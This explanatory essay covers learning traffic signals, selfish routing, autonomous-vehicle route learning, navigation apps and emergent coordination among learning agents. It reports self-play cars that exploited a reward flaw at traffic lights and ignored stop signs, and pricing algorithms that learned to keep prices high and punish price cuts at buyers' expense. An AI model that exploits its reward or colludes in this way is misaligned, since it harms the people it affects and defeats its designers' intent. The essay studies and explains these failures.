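Suppose the next block of the main road has room for 20 cars and already contains 18. At the junction before it, 15 cars on the main road are waiting to enter that block, and ten cars in the side street are waiting to enter another road with only two cars on it. A controller that gives the green light to the longest queue chooses the main road, although only two of the 15 cars will fit.

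A pressure measure subtracts the queue on the road ahead:

| | Cars waiting | Cars queuing ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 15 | 18 | −3 |
| Side street | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Max-pressure control is a fixed rule that gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. In this example it chooses the side street, which gives the next signal time to clear the block. Researchers can also use pressure as a reward, so that a controller learns from what happens after each choice. Mundane and colleagues explain that PressLight, a widely used learning controller, does this.

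A signal rewarded only for shortening its own queue is not penalised for the congestion it causes by sending cars into a full block. A pressure reward counts some of that congestion, but it covers only the neighbouring roads, so the signal may still contribute to a jam two junctions away.

Pressure does not prevent starvation either. If one car waits in a side street and 20 wait on the main road, with clear roads ahead of both, the pressures are 1 and 20. The side street gets a green light only when its queue grows or the main road's shrinks, so its one driver could wait a very long time. The throughput reward in the saturated example is worse, because it never gives the side street a green light, however long its queue becomes.

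At a single junction with clear exits, there is no queue ahead to subtract, so max pressure simply serves the longest queue. That may be why the two fixed rules performed similarly in the crossroads experiment. The advantage of using pressure in a network can't be measured at an isolated junction.

### Training on one objective and judging by another

A city may care about things that its signals' reward does not measure. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this case by training two kinds of controller, a deep Q-network and PressLight, in a traffic simulator called CityFlow. They then ran the controllers in SUMO, a second simulator that stood in for the real world, and judged them by an objective that the controllers had not trained on.

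The researchers used ten road networks from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place provided one network with a single signal and one with three to 16 signals. Each of the four hidden objectives was a weighted sum of several penalties, with the weights shown below, and a controller scored better the lower its total.

| Hidden objective | Queue | Delay | Waiting | CO₂ | Unfairness | Near-collisions |
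|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Emissions | 0.5 | – | – | 2 | – | – |
| Safety | 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Fairness | 0.5 | – | 1 | – | 2 | – |

Unfairness is the largest difference in the number of vehicles served between any two approaches that have vehicles waiting. A near-collision occurs when a vehicle would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. CityFlow cannot calculate emissions or near-collisions, so a controller trained there can improve them only through measures that correlate with them.

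The researchers trained a reference controller in SUMO on each true objective. They call it an oracle, though it is not necessarily the best possible controller. A controller's *regret* is the oracle's score minus its own. Ten networks, four objectives and two kinds of controller gave 80 cases, and the unmodified controller scored worse than the oracle in 79 of them.

The researchers found no existing method for this problem, so they built three from standard components. All three received only a total score for each simulated hour in SUMO.

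- *Reward inference* tries to work out the hidden weights. It trains several test controllers, each on a single cost, and compares their costs with their total scores. Suppose only queues and unfairness mattered. If one controller had costs of 4 and 1 and scored −4, and another had costs of 2 and 3 and scored −7, the weights would have to be 0.5 and 2. The method makes a similar calculation with more data, then retrains the controller in CityFlow on the weights it has inferred.
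- *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* trains controllers on a fixed list of weights and keeps whichever scores best in SUMO.
- *Dynamic reward shaping* searches for good weights step by step, using the scores so far to decide which to try next.

The published scores show how often each method did better or worse than leaving the controller alone. In the remaining cases the score did not change.

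| Method | One signal: better | One signal: worse | Several signals: better | Several signals: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 35 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Multi-objective learning | 30 | 10 | 3 | 37 |
| Dynamic reward shaping | 36 | 4 | 7 | 33 |

Each column is out of 40 cases. All three methods usually helped at a single junction. In the larger networks, reward inference rarely found an improvement, and the other two usually made performance worse.

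Reward inference never did harm because it kept the original controller as an option and used it when nothing else scored better. The other two methods had no such fallback. With a fallback, dynamic reward shaping would have improved 43 cases and harmed none, compared with 42 improved by reward inference. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of the value of keeping a fallback than of the value of inferring the weights.

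When the methods worked, they could remove much of the regret, which is the gap between the network's score and the oracle's. At the single junction in Bullhead City, the unmodified deep Q-network scored −9.06 on fairness and the oracle scored −0.63. Reward inference raised the network's score to −2.22, which removed about 81% of the regret, and dynamic reward shaping raised it to −1.74.

The harm could also be large. In the three-signal Bullhead network, an attempt to adapt PressLight to the emissions objective with dynamic reward shaping raised CO₂ by 60%, from 1,243 to 1,989 kg per hour, and reduced the number of vehicles served from 4,142 to 3,146.

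### Better scores from worse traffic

A city might not want some of the improvements. In the seven-signal Ingolstadt network, reward inference improved the deep Q-network's emissions score and cut total CO₂ by about a fifth. But the signals served 26% fewer vehicles, average travel time rose from 83 to 130 seconds, and emissions per vehicle served rose by about 6%.

The safety objective had a similar effect even on the oracle, the controller trained directly on that objective. At the single junction in Cologne, the oracle served 1,001 vehicles in an hour instead of 1,994, and the average trip took 371 seconds instead of 55. Cars standing in a queue are unlikely to collide, and the objective penalises queues with only a quarter of the weight it gives near-collisions. Training on the right formula would not solve this problem, because the formula leaves out getting people to their destinations,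 which the city presumably wants. The outcome depended on the junction, though, and in Bullhead City the safety oracle served as many vehicles as the original controller.

Al Rafi and colleagues found another flaw while designing the fairness objective. Their first version counted only queues and unfairness, and it scored a controller that produced gridlock better than a fair one. When no approach can move, all of them serve the same number of vehicles, so the difference used to measure unfairness is close to zero. In the side-street example, this difference is 60 with permanent green for the main road, 47 when both roads are served, and zero when neither is. The researchers fixed the flaw by adding the waiting cost, which is far larger in gridlock.

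The results for max-pressure control also suggest that using pressure to control signals can leave some drivers waiting too long. At the single junction in Bullhead City, max-pressure control scored worse on the fairness objective than a fixed timer, at −101.8 against −11.8. Yet in tests at the same junction with short-range sensors, its average travel time was 123 seconds, against 183 for the timer. A few very long waits could explain both results, though the researchers do not examine the cause.

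These results come from a single random seed, and the study leaves out pedestrians. The scores also depend on the size of the network, so a regret of 2 in Tempe does not mean the same thing as a regret of 2 in Hangzhou.

### From simulators to real streets

Even a good reward will not help if the controller cannot observe the traffic properly. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month field study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported no data. The others were missing an average of 29% of their measurements.

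The researchers tested the effect of poor data by adding random errors to the vehicle counts. In the 16-signal Hangzhou network, the deep Q-network's average travel time was 359 seconds with accurate counts and 602 seconds with large errors (a standard deviation of 10). A fixed timer, which uses no sensors, took 559 seconds. Max pressure, a simple rule, took 397 seconds with the same large errors, and the deep Q-network was slightly faster than that only when its own counts were accurate. A method that estimated the true counts reduced the deep Q-network's time with large errors to 455 seconds.

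Many real signals show a countdown before they change, so a controller's choice takes effect only later, when the traffic may be different. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds in changing the lights did more damage than any other type of change the researchers tested. Two methods that predicted the traffic at the moment the lights would change removed most of the damage. Training the controller with the delay but without a prediction helped much less.

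Zhang and colleagues note that many cities use two older adaptive signal systems, SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust signal timing using rules and traffic models instead of reinforcement learning. They add that such systems mainly serve vehicles and often need changes to accommodate pedestrians or cyclists.

All the results for learned controllers in this section come from simulations. Poudel and colleagues, for example, report that their controller cut waiting by 79% for pedestrians and 65% for vehicles compared with fixed timing. They based the number of travellers on video and Wi-Fi records from the campus street they simulated, but they did not install the controller there. The percentages are predictions, and confirming them would require measuring waits at the real crossings before and after installing the controller.

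## What happens when cars and traffic lights each optimise for themselves?

Each driver's choice of route affects how long other people's trips take. Economists and mathematicians used examples small enough to solve by hand to work out the basic effects, long before anyone trained a car to choose a route.

### Two roads and the cost of selfish choice

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so the trip takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them do and 60 if they all do.

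The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster if anyone uses the wide one. Every driver therefore has a reason to take the narrow road, and they all spend 60 minutes on it. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who is the only one to switch to the wide road still takes 60 minutes.

If x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average trip in minutes is

60(1 − x) + 60x × x = 60(1 − x + x²).

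The average travel time is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. Nobody's trip is longer than before, but the split doesn't last, because each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

The problem is an externality, the delay each driver causes others. With 1,000 drivers, each extra car on the narrow road adds 0.06 minutes to the trip of everyone else there. Once 500 drivers are using it, one more spends 30 minutes driving and adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' trips. Together, that equals the 60 minutes the driver would have spent on the wide road. Every driver after that adds more to the group's total travel time by taking the narrow road than by taking the wide one, but drivers count only their own time.

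Pigou's example is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because the drivers gain nothing if they all "cooperate" by taking the wide road. Each trip would then take 60 minutes, the same as when they all take the narrow road. The group gains only if some drivers take the slower wide road while others take the faster narrow one, and the drivers could share the burden by taking turns.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that when drivers choose routes selfishly and the delay on every road is linear, the average trip at equilibrium is at most 4/3 as long as under the best possible assignment of routes. Linear means that the delay has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic and a and b are non-negative constants. This limit holds for any network, and Pigou's two roads reach it, since 60/45 is 4/3.

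The limit no longer applies when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road took 60x¹⁰ minutes, it would stay quick until it was nearly full. Selfish drivers would still average 60 minutes, but the best split would put about 79% of them on the narrow road and cut the average to about 17 minutes. Real junctions behave somewhat like this, because queues grow sharply as traffic approaches the junction's capacity.

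When drivers each choose their own fastest route, a new road can make every trip longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a network in 1968, and Smith (2009) works through the numbers in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*. Six units of traffic divide equally between two routes, and each trip takes 83 time units. Each route has one section that is fast when empty but clogs easily, and another that always takes at least 50. A new link lets drivers combine the two sections that are fast when empty. The first driver to try it would take only 70, so others follow, until two units of traffic use each of the three routes and every trip takes 92.

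No driver can then do better by being the only one to change route, although all of them would be better off if nobody used the link. This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than Pigou's example is. Planners could restore the original trips without demolishing the link by setting a high enough toll or a low enough speed limit on it.

### Cars that want the same outcome and miss it

In Pigou's example, each driver wants the others to take the wide road. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, studied a case without that conflict. They simulated 22 drivers who make the same trip every day and choose between two routes. Traffic on the shorter route must give way to traffic from the longer one.

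When everyone takes the shorter route, nobody has to give way and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds, compared with 65.9 seconds when everyone takes the longer route. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria because a driver who switches alone to the shorter route has to wait for the others to pass, and one who switches alone to the longer route has to drive further. The shorter-route equilibrium is better, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly describes the longer-route equilibrium as the best.

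All the drivers are better off when everyone takes the shorter route, and none can gain by switching to another. As in Stag Hunt, they only have to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

The researchers first let simulated human drivers settle on the shorter route, then replaced some of them with learning cars while the remaining humans kept to the same route. When only one car was learning, every algorithm they tried quickly found the right choice. Next, they replaced ten drivers at once and trained the cars for about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years of daily trips. The table shows the average trip for all 22 vehicles afterwards.

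| Ten cars trained with | Average trip |
|---|---|
| No learning cars, everyone on the shorter route | 53.1 s |
| MAPPO | 54.0 s |
| IPPO | 57.4 s |
| No learning cars, everyone on the longer route | 65.9 s |
| QMIX | 67.0 s |
| VDN | 68.0 s |
| IQL | 68.3 s |
| MASAC | 69.7 s |
| ISAC | 71.8 s |

Only MAPPO and IPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO, converged on the good solution, and they took around 6,000 days. With the other five algorithms, the cars kept choosing each route about half the time, which made trips longer than if everyone had agreed on the worse route.

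Some algorithms failed even when only four cars were learning, though the task should have been easy. Ten cars with two choices each have only 1,024 combinations, and the cars could have succeeded by making the same choices as the drivers they replaced.

An invented version of the game helps explain why. Suppose the longer route always takes 66 seconds, and the shorter one takes 50 seconds plus 3 for every car on the longer one. When everyone else is on the shorter route, it is 16 seconds faster. But early in training, the ten cars choose almost at random. An average of 4.5 of the other nine cars then take the longer route, which reduces the shorter route's advantage to 2.5 seconds. On about one day in four, at least six of them take the longer route, and it is faster. Each car is therefore trying to learn which route is better from results that depend heavily on what the other cars chose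 that day.

Psarou and colleagues suggest further reasons why particular algorithms failed. ISAC and MASAC reuse old experience in a way that can make neural networks unstable. QMIX and VDN are designed for teams, so they may not suit cars that each have their own reward.

The failure didn't always hurt everyone. When the researchers began with all the drivers on the longer route, the five unsuccessful algorithms sent some cars onto the shorter one, where they had to give way. Those cars took 8 to 14 seconds longer than if they had stayed. The 12 human drivers saved about two seconds each because they had priority and fewer cars around them.

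Human drivers on real roads would also react. In another test, the researchers let the human drivers switch routes with a probability of 10%. Even IPPO and MAPPO, the two successful algorithms, then failed to preserve the good solution. The average trip rose to about 70 seconds with IPPO and 72 with MAPPO.

Psarou and colleagues argue that cars would have to do some of their learning in real traffic, because no simulator yet models human route choice well enough for them to finish learning before they go on the road. Their own experiment is far simpler than a city, with identical traffic every day and only two routes. It shows that learning cars can fail at an easy task, but not how much delay they would cause in a real city.

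*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test on maps of real places, from the small French town of St. Arnoult, with 222 drivers, to Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035. The researchers replaced 40% of the drivers with learning cars and tried four algorithms in three places. The cars beat the earlier human average only in St. Arnoult with QMIX, in two runs out of three. QMIX was among the algorithms that failed on the two-route network, so an algorithm's success on one network is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

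A fixed rule did better than all four algorithms in all three places. It sent each car along the route that would be quickest on empty roads. In St. Arnoult, cars that followed this rule averaged 3.01 minutes, compared with 3.15 for all drivers before the change. But human drivers then averaged 3.25 minutes, and the overall average stayed at 3.15. The rule appears to have moved delay from those cars to the human drivers.

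### Six rewards for the same cars

Cars that learn can be rewarded for something other than keeping their own trips short. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) compared six rewards on the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*.

Each of 1,200 simulated drivers had a fixed starting point, destination and departure time, and a choice of three routes. After 1,000 days, the researchers replaced 377 of them with learning cars, each with its own deep Q-network. The cars trained for 3,000 days while the human drivers' habits stayed fixed. Then both groups learned for another 2,000 days.

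Each car tried to minimise a weighted sum of four travel times: its own, the average for the learning cars, the average for the human drivers, and the average for everyone. The table shows how much travel time each group saved compared with before the change, averaged over three runs. A negative figure means trips took longer.

| Reward | What each car minimises | Learning cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
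|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | 4.57% | −0.70% | 0.96% |
| Competitive | Twice its own time, minus the human drivers' time | 4.59% | −0.75% | 0.93% |
| Social | Half its own time, half everyone's | 4.21% | −0.66% | 0.87% |
| Collaborative | Half its own time, half the learning cars' | 4.28% | −0.71% | 0.86% |
| Altruistic | Everyone's time | −23.06% | 0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious | The negative of the human drivers' time | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

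In the first four cases, the cars gained by crowding onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The human drivers' losses were small, and the cars' gains outweighed them in the overall average. The four rewards produced such similar results that three runs are not enough to rank them. The effects varied across town, and some human drivers gained while others lost.

Selfish cars improved the average, probably because the simulated human drivers did not always choose the route they expected to be quickest. With a setting in the middle of the researchers' range, a driver choosing between two routes would take one that seemed two minutes slower about 27% of the time. This left good routes underused, so a car that chose more consistently could benefit. In *URB*, the human drivers always picked the route that seemed best to them, so the cars had less to gain.

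The altruistic reward produced one of the worst results. Human drivers saved 0.27%, while the cars' own trips became 23% longer. Akman and colleagues observe that these cars spread onto slower routes, and that their reward improved less steadily during training than any other. They take this as a sign that the behaviour was hard to learn.

They don't say what made it hard, but the size of the reward signal may explain it. An altruistic car's reward was the average travel time of drivers who set off within five minutes of it. If there were 200 of them, a car that chose a route two minutes slower than necessary would add only 0.6 seconds to the average through its own delay. A selfish car's reward would reflect the full two minutes. Hundreds of other cars were trying out routes at the same time, and their choices moved the average far more, so an altruistic car's reward gave little indication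 of whether it had chosen well.

The social reward fits this explanation. It weighted everyone's time and the car's own time equally, and the car's own time still gave each car a clear signal about its choice.

Training failed to find a good policy for the cars given the altruistic reward, as it did for the signal controller rewarded for reducing waiting time. If the goal was to reduce everyone's travel time, the reward was not misspecified, because it measured that time. The cars were not reward hacking either, since they did badly on their own reward. Agents can learn from a group's result, as the success of common rewards in the SocialJax games shows, but when 377 cars learn separately, each can infer little from that result about what it should do.

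The malicious cars slowed human drivers down, but they slowed themselves down much more, which their reward didn't count. Some of them took the longest route. Akman and colleagues point out that this route had priority at several junctions, so cars on it could hold up queues on the other two routes.

The selfish cars' advantage would probably not last as more people bought them. In *RouteRL* (2025), Akman, Psarou and colleagues simulated traffic in Manhattan and found that learning cars arrived sooner than human drivers under every reward tested, but the gap narrowed when the cars' share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%. As in Pigou's example, a quick route slows as more drivers take it.

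### Signals and drivers that respond to each other

Drivers also react to traffic lights. If a signal gives one road more green time, that road becomes quicker and attracts more traffic, which may lead the signal to change again.

*Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, by the mathematician Mike Smith (1979), considers a case where drivers can choose their route and signals are set by Webster's method, a standard technique. The method severely reduced the amount of traffic that the network could carry. Smith's 2009 paper explains how this happens when signals adjust to cut delay.

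Suppose two routes to the same destination meet at a traffic signal. Before any wait at the signal, Route 1 takes 10 minutes to drive and Route 2 takes 12. Route 2 is twice as wide, so with a permanent green light it could pass 60 cars a minute, compared with 30 for Route 1. Most drivers currently use Route 1, where they wait four minutes at the signal, while those on Route 2 wait two. Both trips take 14 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

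A signal designed to cut the current delay now moves some green time to Route 1, where more drivers are waiting and each of them waits longer. The waits might become 3.5 minutes on Route 1 and 2.5 on Route 2. Because Route 2 takes two minutes longer to drive, Route 1 is now a minute quicker overall, and some drivers switch to it until the two trips take equally long. By then the wait on Route 1 is again two minutes longer than on Route 2, so the signal moves more green time to Route 1 and the cycle repeats.

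All the traffic and all the green time end up on Route 1. The junction can then pass 30 cars a minute, although it could pass 60 if everyone used Route 2. If 40 cars arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute.

The lights and driverless cars in ScienceAlert's example had different objectives, but in Smith's example the signal and the drivers both act to reduce delay. Each signal change would reduce delay if drivers kept to their routes, and each route change saves time for the driver who makes it. The harm comes from measuring delay as if the current traffic were fixed.

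Smith's answer was a signal policy called P0. If s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of cars per minute that each road can pass with a permanent green light, and d₁ and d₂ are the waits at the signal, P0 sets the green times so that

s₁d₁ = s₂d₂.

In the example, s₂ is twice s₁, so P0 requires drivers on the narrow road to wait twice as long as those on the wide one. The waits of four and two minutes already satisfy this rule, since 30 × 4 and 60 × 2 are both 120. P0 therefore keeps the green times unchanged at the point where the delay-cutting signal began to shift them.

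The table shows what happens when traffic increases and both waits grow by half.

| | Route 1 (narrow) | Route 2 (wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 10 min | 12 min |
| Wait in moderate traffic | 4 min | 2 min |
| **Trip in moderate traffic** | **14 min** | **14 min** |
| Wait in heavier traffic | 6 min | 3 min |
| **Trip in heavier traffic** | **16 min** | **15 min** |

In heavier traffic, the wide road becomes quicker and drivers switch to it. When demand is very high, they all use it, and the junction can pass 60 cars a minute. P0 achieves this by making cars on the narrow road wait longer than they would under a signal designed to cut delay.

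A traffic light that learns is unlikely to discover such a policy if its designers train it on traffic that never changes route. Even if the simulated drivers did change route in response to the light, they might take days to do so. Mundane and colleagues' crossroads controller made a choice every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives a day after a choice has practically no weight in that choice.

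Smith also shows that the change from good to bad traffic can be abrupt. In another example, two identical roads meet at a signal that gives each one green time in proportion to its traffic. If slightly more drivers choose one road, it becomes more crowded, which discourages others, but it also gets more green time, which attracts them. When total demand is low, crowding matters more and an even split can last. Above a certain level, the extra green time matters more, and a small imbalance grows until one road takes all the traffic.

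Max-pressure control can also perform poorly when drivers choose routes selfishly. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (2019) shows that it then doesn't always get the most traffic through, even if demand is within what the network can carry. In the network studied there, P0 does get the most traffic through.

P0 is designed to maximise capacity, but at moderate demand it can leave a network in a poor state. In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, including Smith, (2025) found that the same demand can lead to several stable equilibria with different total travel times. Which one occurs can depend on whether demand has been rising or falling, so a network could perform differently before and after a busy period even with the same number of cars.

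In the original examples, queues also take up no road space. *With spatial queueing the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy* (2023) gives a case where P0 fails to maximise capacity once queues do take up space, even if the roads have plenty of room for them. This matters on city streets prone to spillback.

All these results are mathematical, so they show that a signal can reduce capacity by cutting delay, but not how often signals on real streets do so.

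### Navigation apps on real streets

Drivers in Pigou's example know how long each road takes. Until recently, few real drivers did, and many kept to the main road because they couldn't tell that a side street was quicker. Navigation apps give them that information, which makes real traffic more like Pigou's example.

Residents have complained for years about navigation apps sending traffic down their streets. WGBH's *The Road Less Traveled* (2016) describes a street in Sherman Oaks, Los Angeles, where a resident counted 30 cars waiting and a neighbour blamed Waze, which had almost two million users in the city at the time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports similar concerns in Tremuson, a French town of fewer than 2,200 people. It explains that the apps optimise each driver's trip without taking account of local authorities'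 traffic plans. *Routes of Health Final Report*, available on the city of Bellevue's website, warns that apps direct hurried drivers onto streets near schools and parks.

Reason's *The War on Waze* argues that politicians cause the traffic jams and use the app as a scapegoat. Politicians and the app could both contribute, since drivers would have less reason to leave a main road that was flowing well. The two causes suggest different remedies, but residents' complaints can't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would take traffic counts on the same streets with and without the app's directions, at times when the main roads were equally busy.

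Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes a simulation in which the transport researcher Alexandre Bayen compared a motorway after an accident with no drivers using apps and with 20% using them. With the apps, so many drivers tried to leave the motorway that queues built up at the exits, which made congestion on the motorway worse and blocked the side streets and their junctions.

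*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated cities using route recommendations from real services, including Google Maps and TomTom. In light traffic, the recommendations reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions only when few drivers followed them. As more did, the benefit shrank, and in some cases emissions rose. Although one driver's detour around a jam can help everyone, many drivers taking the same detour can cause another jam.

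The best field evidence comes from an experiment by Google Research in ten large US cities. Over six months, Google Maps alternated between its usual directions and a version that steered some trips away from chosen congested stretches of road, onto alternatives with similar travel times and road types. Both versions ran in the same cities, so other changes in traffic are much less likely to distort this comparison than one based on residents' memories.

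Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption per mile fell by 0.5% to 1%. Pigou's example predicts this effect when some drivers leave the crowded road, although the effect here was much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Google was testing its own product. The experiment was about congested roads, so we can't tell from it how much traffic the ordinary version of the app sends down residential streets.

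The 4/3 limit doesn't settle that question either, because it covers only drivers' travel time. A family on a quiet street bears the noise and danger of the extra cars, but drivers' travel times don't include those losses. A route that saves drivers time on average can still be bad for the neighbourhood.

### When cars learn useful conventions

Separate choices can also lead to good results. Many driving rules are conventions, which benefit everyone as long as enough people follow the same one. When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can pass if both keep right or both keep left, and they have a problem only if they choose differently.

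Learning can produce such a convention without anybody writing it down. If cars earn 1 for passing each other safely and 0 for getting stuck, and 60% of them happen to keep right, a car that keeps right earns 0.6 on average and one that keeps left earns 0.4. Training makes keeping right more common, which increases its advantage, until nearly every car does it.

Researchers use this effect in *self-play*, where a driving policy learns by sharing the road with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) says Gigaflow, a system published the same year, showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes another self-play study whose cars reached their goals over 99% of the time, with very few collisions.

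These cars also had to coordinate, and they did it much better than most of the ten in the two-route experiment. One likely reason is that a single policy controlled every car, so any improvement reached all of them at once and no car had to predict what differently trained cars would do.

The disadvantage is that the convention can fail when the cars meet a driver who learned elsewhere. If the 60% had happened to keep left, training would have led just as surely to all the cars keeping left, which is useless in a country where people keep right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce effective but "alien" conventions that don't work with human drivers.

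As a remedy, training also favoured behaviour similar to 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The cars still learned mainly from self-play, with a simple reward for reaching their goals safely. The trained cars coordinated with recordings of human drivers they had not seen in training. The recorded drivers could not react to the cars, whereas people on a real road would.

Self-play also fails to teach cars rules they can manage without. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a detailed map of the city where they hope to use them. On standard tests, the cars did worse than Gigaflow, partly because they exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Cars that meet only copies of themselves may find another way to share a junction, so designers who want them to stop have to reward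 stopping.

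## What separates benign coordination from harmful competition?

We can't judge a group of systems only by whether they work together, because coordination can help people or harm them. Passengers benefit when cars all keep right, but customers pay more when sellers all keep their prices high.

### Conflict and harm are separate questions

The distinction depends on whether the systems' interests conflict, so that one gains at another's expense, and on whether the result is good for everyone it affects, including people who take no part in the interaction. Any combination of answers to these two questions is possible.

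| | Good for those affected | Bad for those affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests mostly agree** | Cars all keep to the same side of the road | Sellers keep prices high together |
| **Interests mostly conflict** | Sellers undercut each other | Agents strip an orchard bare |

Whether sellers share an interest depends on the situation. If two sellers compete only once, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and buyers benefit. If they compete every day and can respond to each other's price cuts, both may earn more by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

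The orchard is a simulation much like the earlier 12-agent apple game, where apples don't grow back in an area once agents have eaten them all. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one to seven agents there. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs. With five or more, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate everything. As the group grows, each agent suffers a smaller share of the loss when its eating slows regrowth.

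### How pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each controlled by a learning algorithm. Each product cost 1 to make. In every period, both algorithms simultaneously chose from 15 prices, with only the previous period's prices as input. Each algorithm's reward was its profit. They used essentially the same correction rule as the agents in Gathering, but stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

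The researchers measured the result by

profit gain = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller after training, π_N is the profit when the sellers compete in a single period, and π_M is the profit when they set prices together like a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%.

The table applies the study's demand formula to 1,000 potential buyers. The benefit to buyers is the value they receive beyond what they pay.

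| | Competitive prices (about 1.47) | Monopoly prices (about 1.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of both sellers | 446 | 675 |
| Benefit to buyers | 715 | 327 |
| **Total** | **1,161** | **1,002** |

High prices help the sellers, but buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

At monopoly prices, each seller earns about 337 per period. A seller that undercuts its rival by lowering its price to 1.66 earns about 412, a gain of 75. But if the rival retaliates and both charge competitive prices for just the next period, the first seller earns 223 instead of 337. That loss of 114 is worth about 108 at the study's discount factor of 0.95, which is more than the gain, so the price cut is unprofitable.

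The algorithms learned to retaliate when one of them cut its price. They charged lower prices for a while and then gradually returned to the earlier level.

Prices were much closer to competitive levels when retaliation could not deter undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.35, the discounted loss from even a permanent price war would be only about 61, less than the 75 gained by undercutting. The average profit gain then fell to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, also made only modest extra profits, so their competition benefited buyers.

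High prices alone do not prove that sellers are colluding. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which algorithms with neither memory nor foresight also kept prices high, possibly because they failed to learn. In the setting the study by Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium. The average profit gain in those sessions was 85%, about the same as in all sessions, so mistakes do not explain the high prices.

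The collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but was still substantial with three or four. It was also slow to develop fully. With middling settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is almost a century for a shop that changes its prices every hour. But they began raising prices much earlier, and the researchers deliberately used a slow learning method.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a study of German petrol stations, which began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with competition. The report considers this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, but Calvano and colleagues' stricter standard would also require evidence that stations punished price cuts. Researchers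 have since begun to test language models for collusion.

### When all agents share one reward

The simplest case to judge is a common-reward game, where every agent receives the same reward. No agent can gain at another's expense, because anything that raises one agent's reward raises every agent's reward.

For coordination to be benign, every outcome must give the agents the same reward. Two agents that each earn 1 for winning the same prize have matching rules but opposite interests, since only one can win. They would have a common reward if they formed a team and both earned 1 whenever either won.

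Even with a common reward, agents can get stuck on a worse outcome. Suppose two robots both earn 2 if they meet at the front gate, 1 if they meet at the back gate, and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the back gate, neither can improve the result by switching gates alone. A shared reward also makes learning difficult because it doesn't show which agent earned it, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* explains.

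### Potential games

Agents with different rewards may still move in a common direction. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described *potential games*, in which a single function Φ tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its choice and the others keep theirs,

change in that agent's reward = change in Φ.

Every selfish improvement therefore raises Φ. If there are finitely many combinations of choices and agents improve one at a time, Φ can't rise forever, so the agents eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

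Many games have no single function that rises whenever an agent makes a move that helps itself. Suppose a seeker and a hider each choose between two rooms. The seeker moves to the hider's room, the hider leaves, the seeker follows, and the hider leaves again. Each move helped the agent that made it, but both agents are now back where they started, so no function of their positions could have risen at all four steps.

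A potential game can end badly for its players. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always gains a player 1, so the potential Φ is the number of players who defect. Φ is highest when both defect, which leaves each player with 1 instead of 3.

| Choices | Φ | Total reward |
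|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 1 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

Each selfish step raises the potential by 1 and lowers the total reward by 2.

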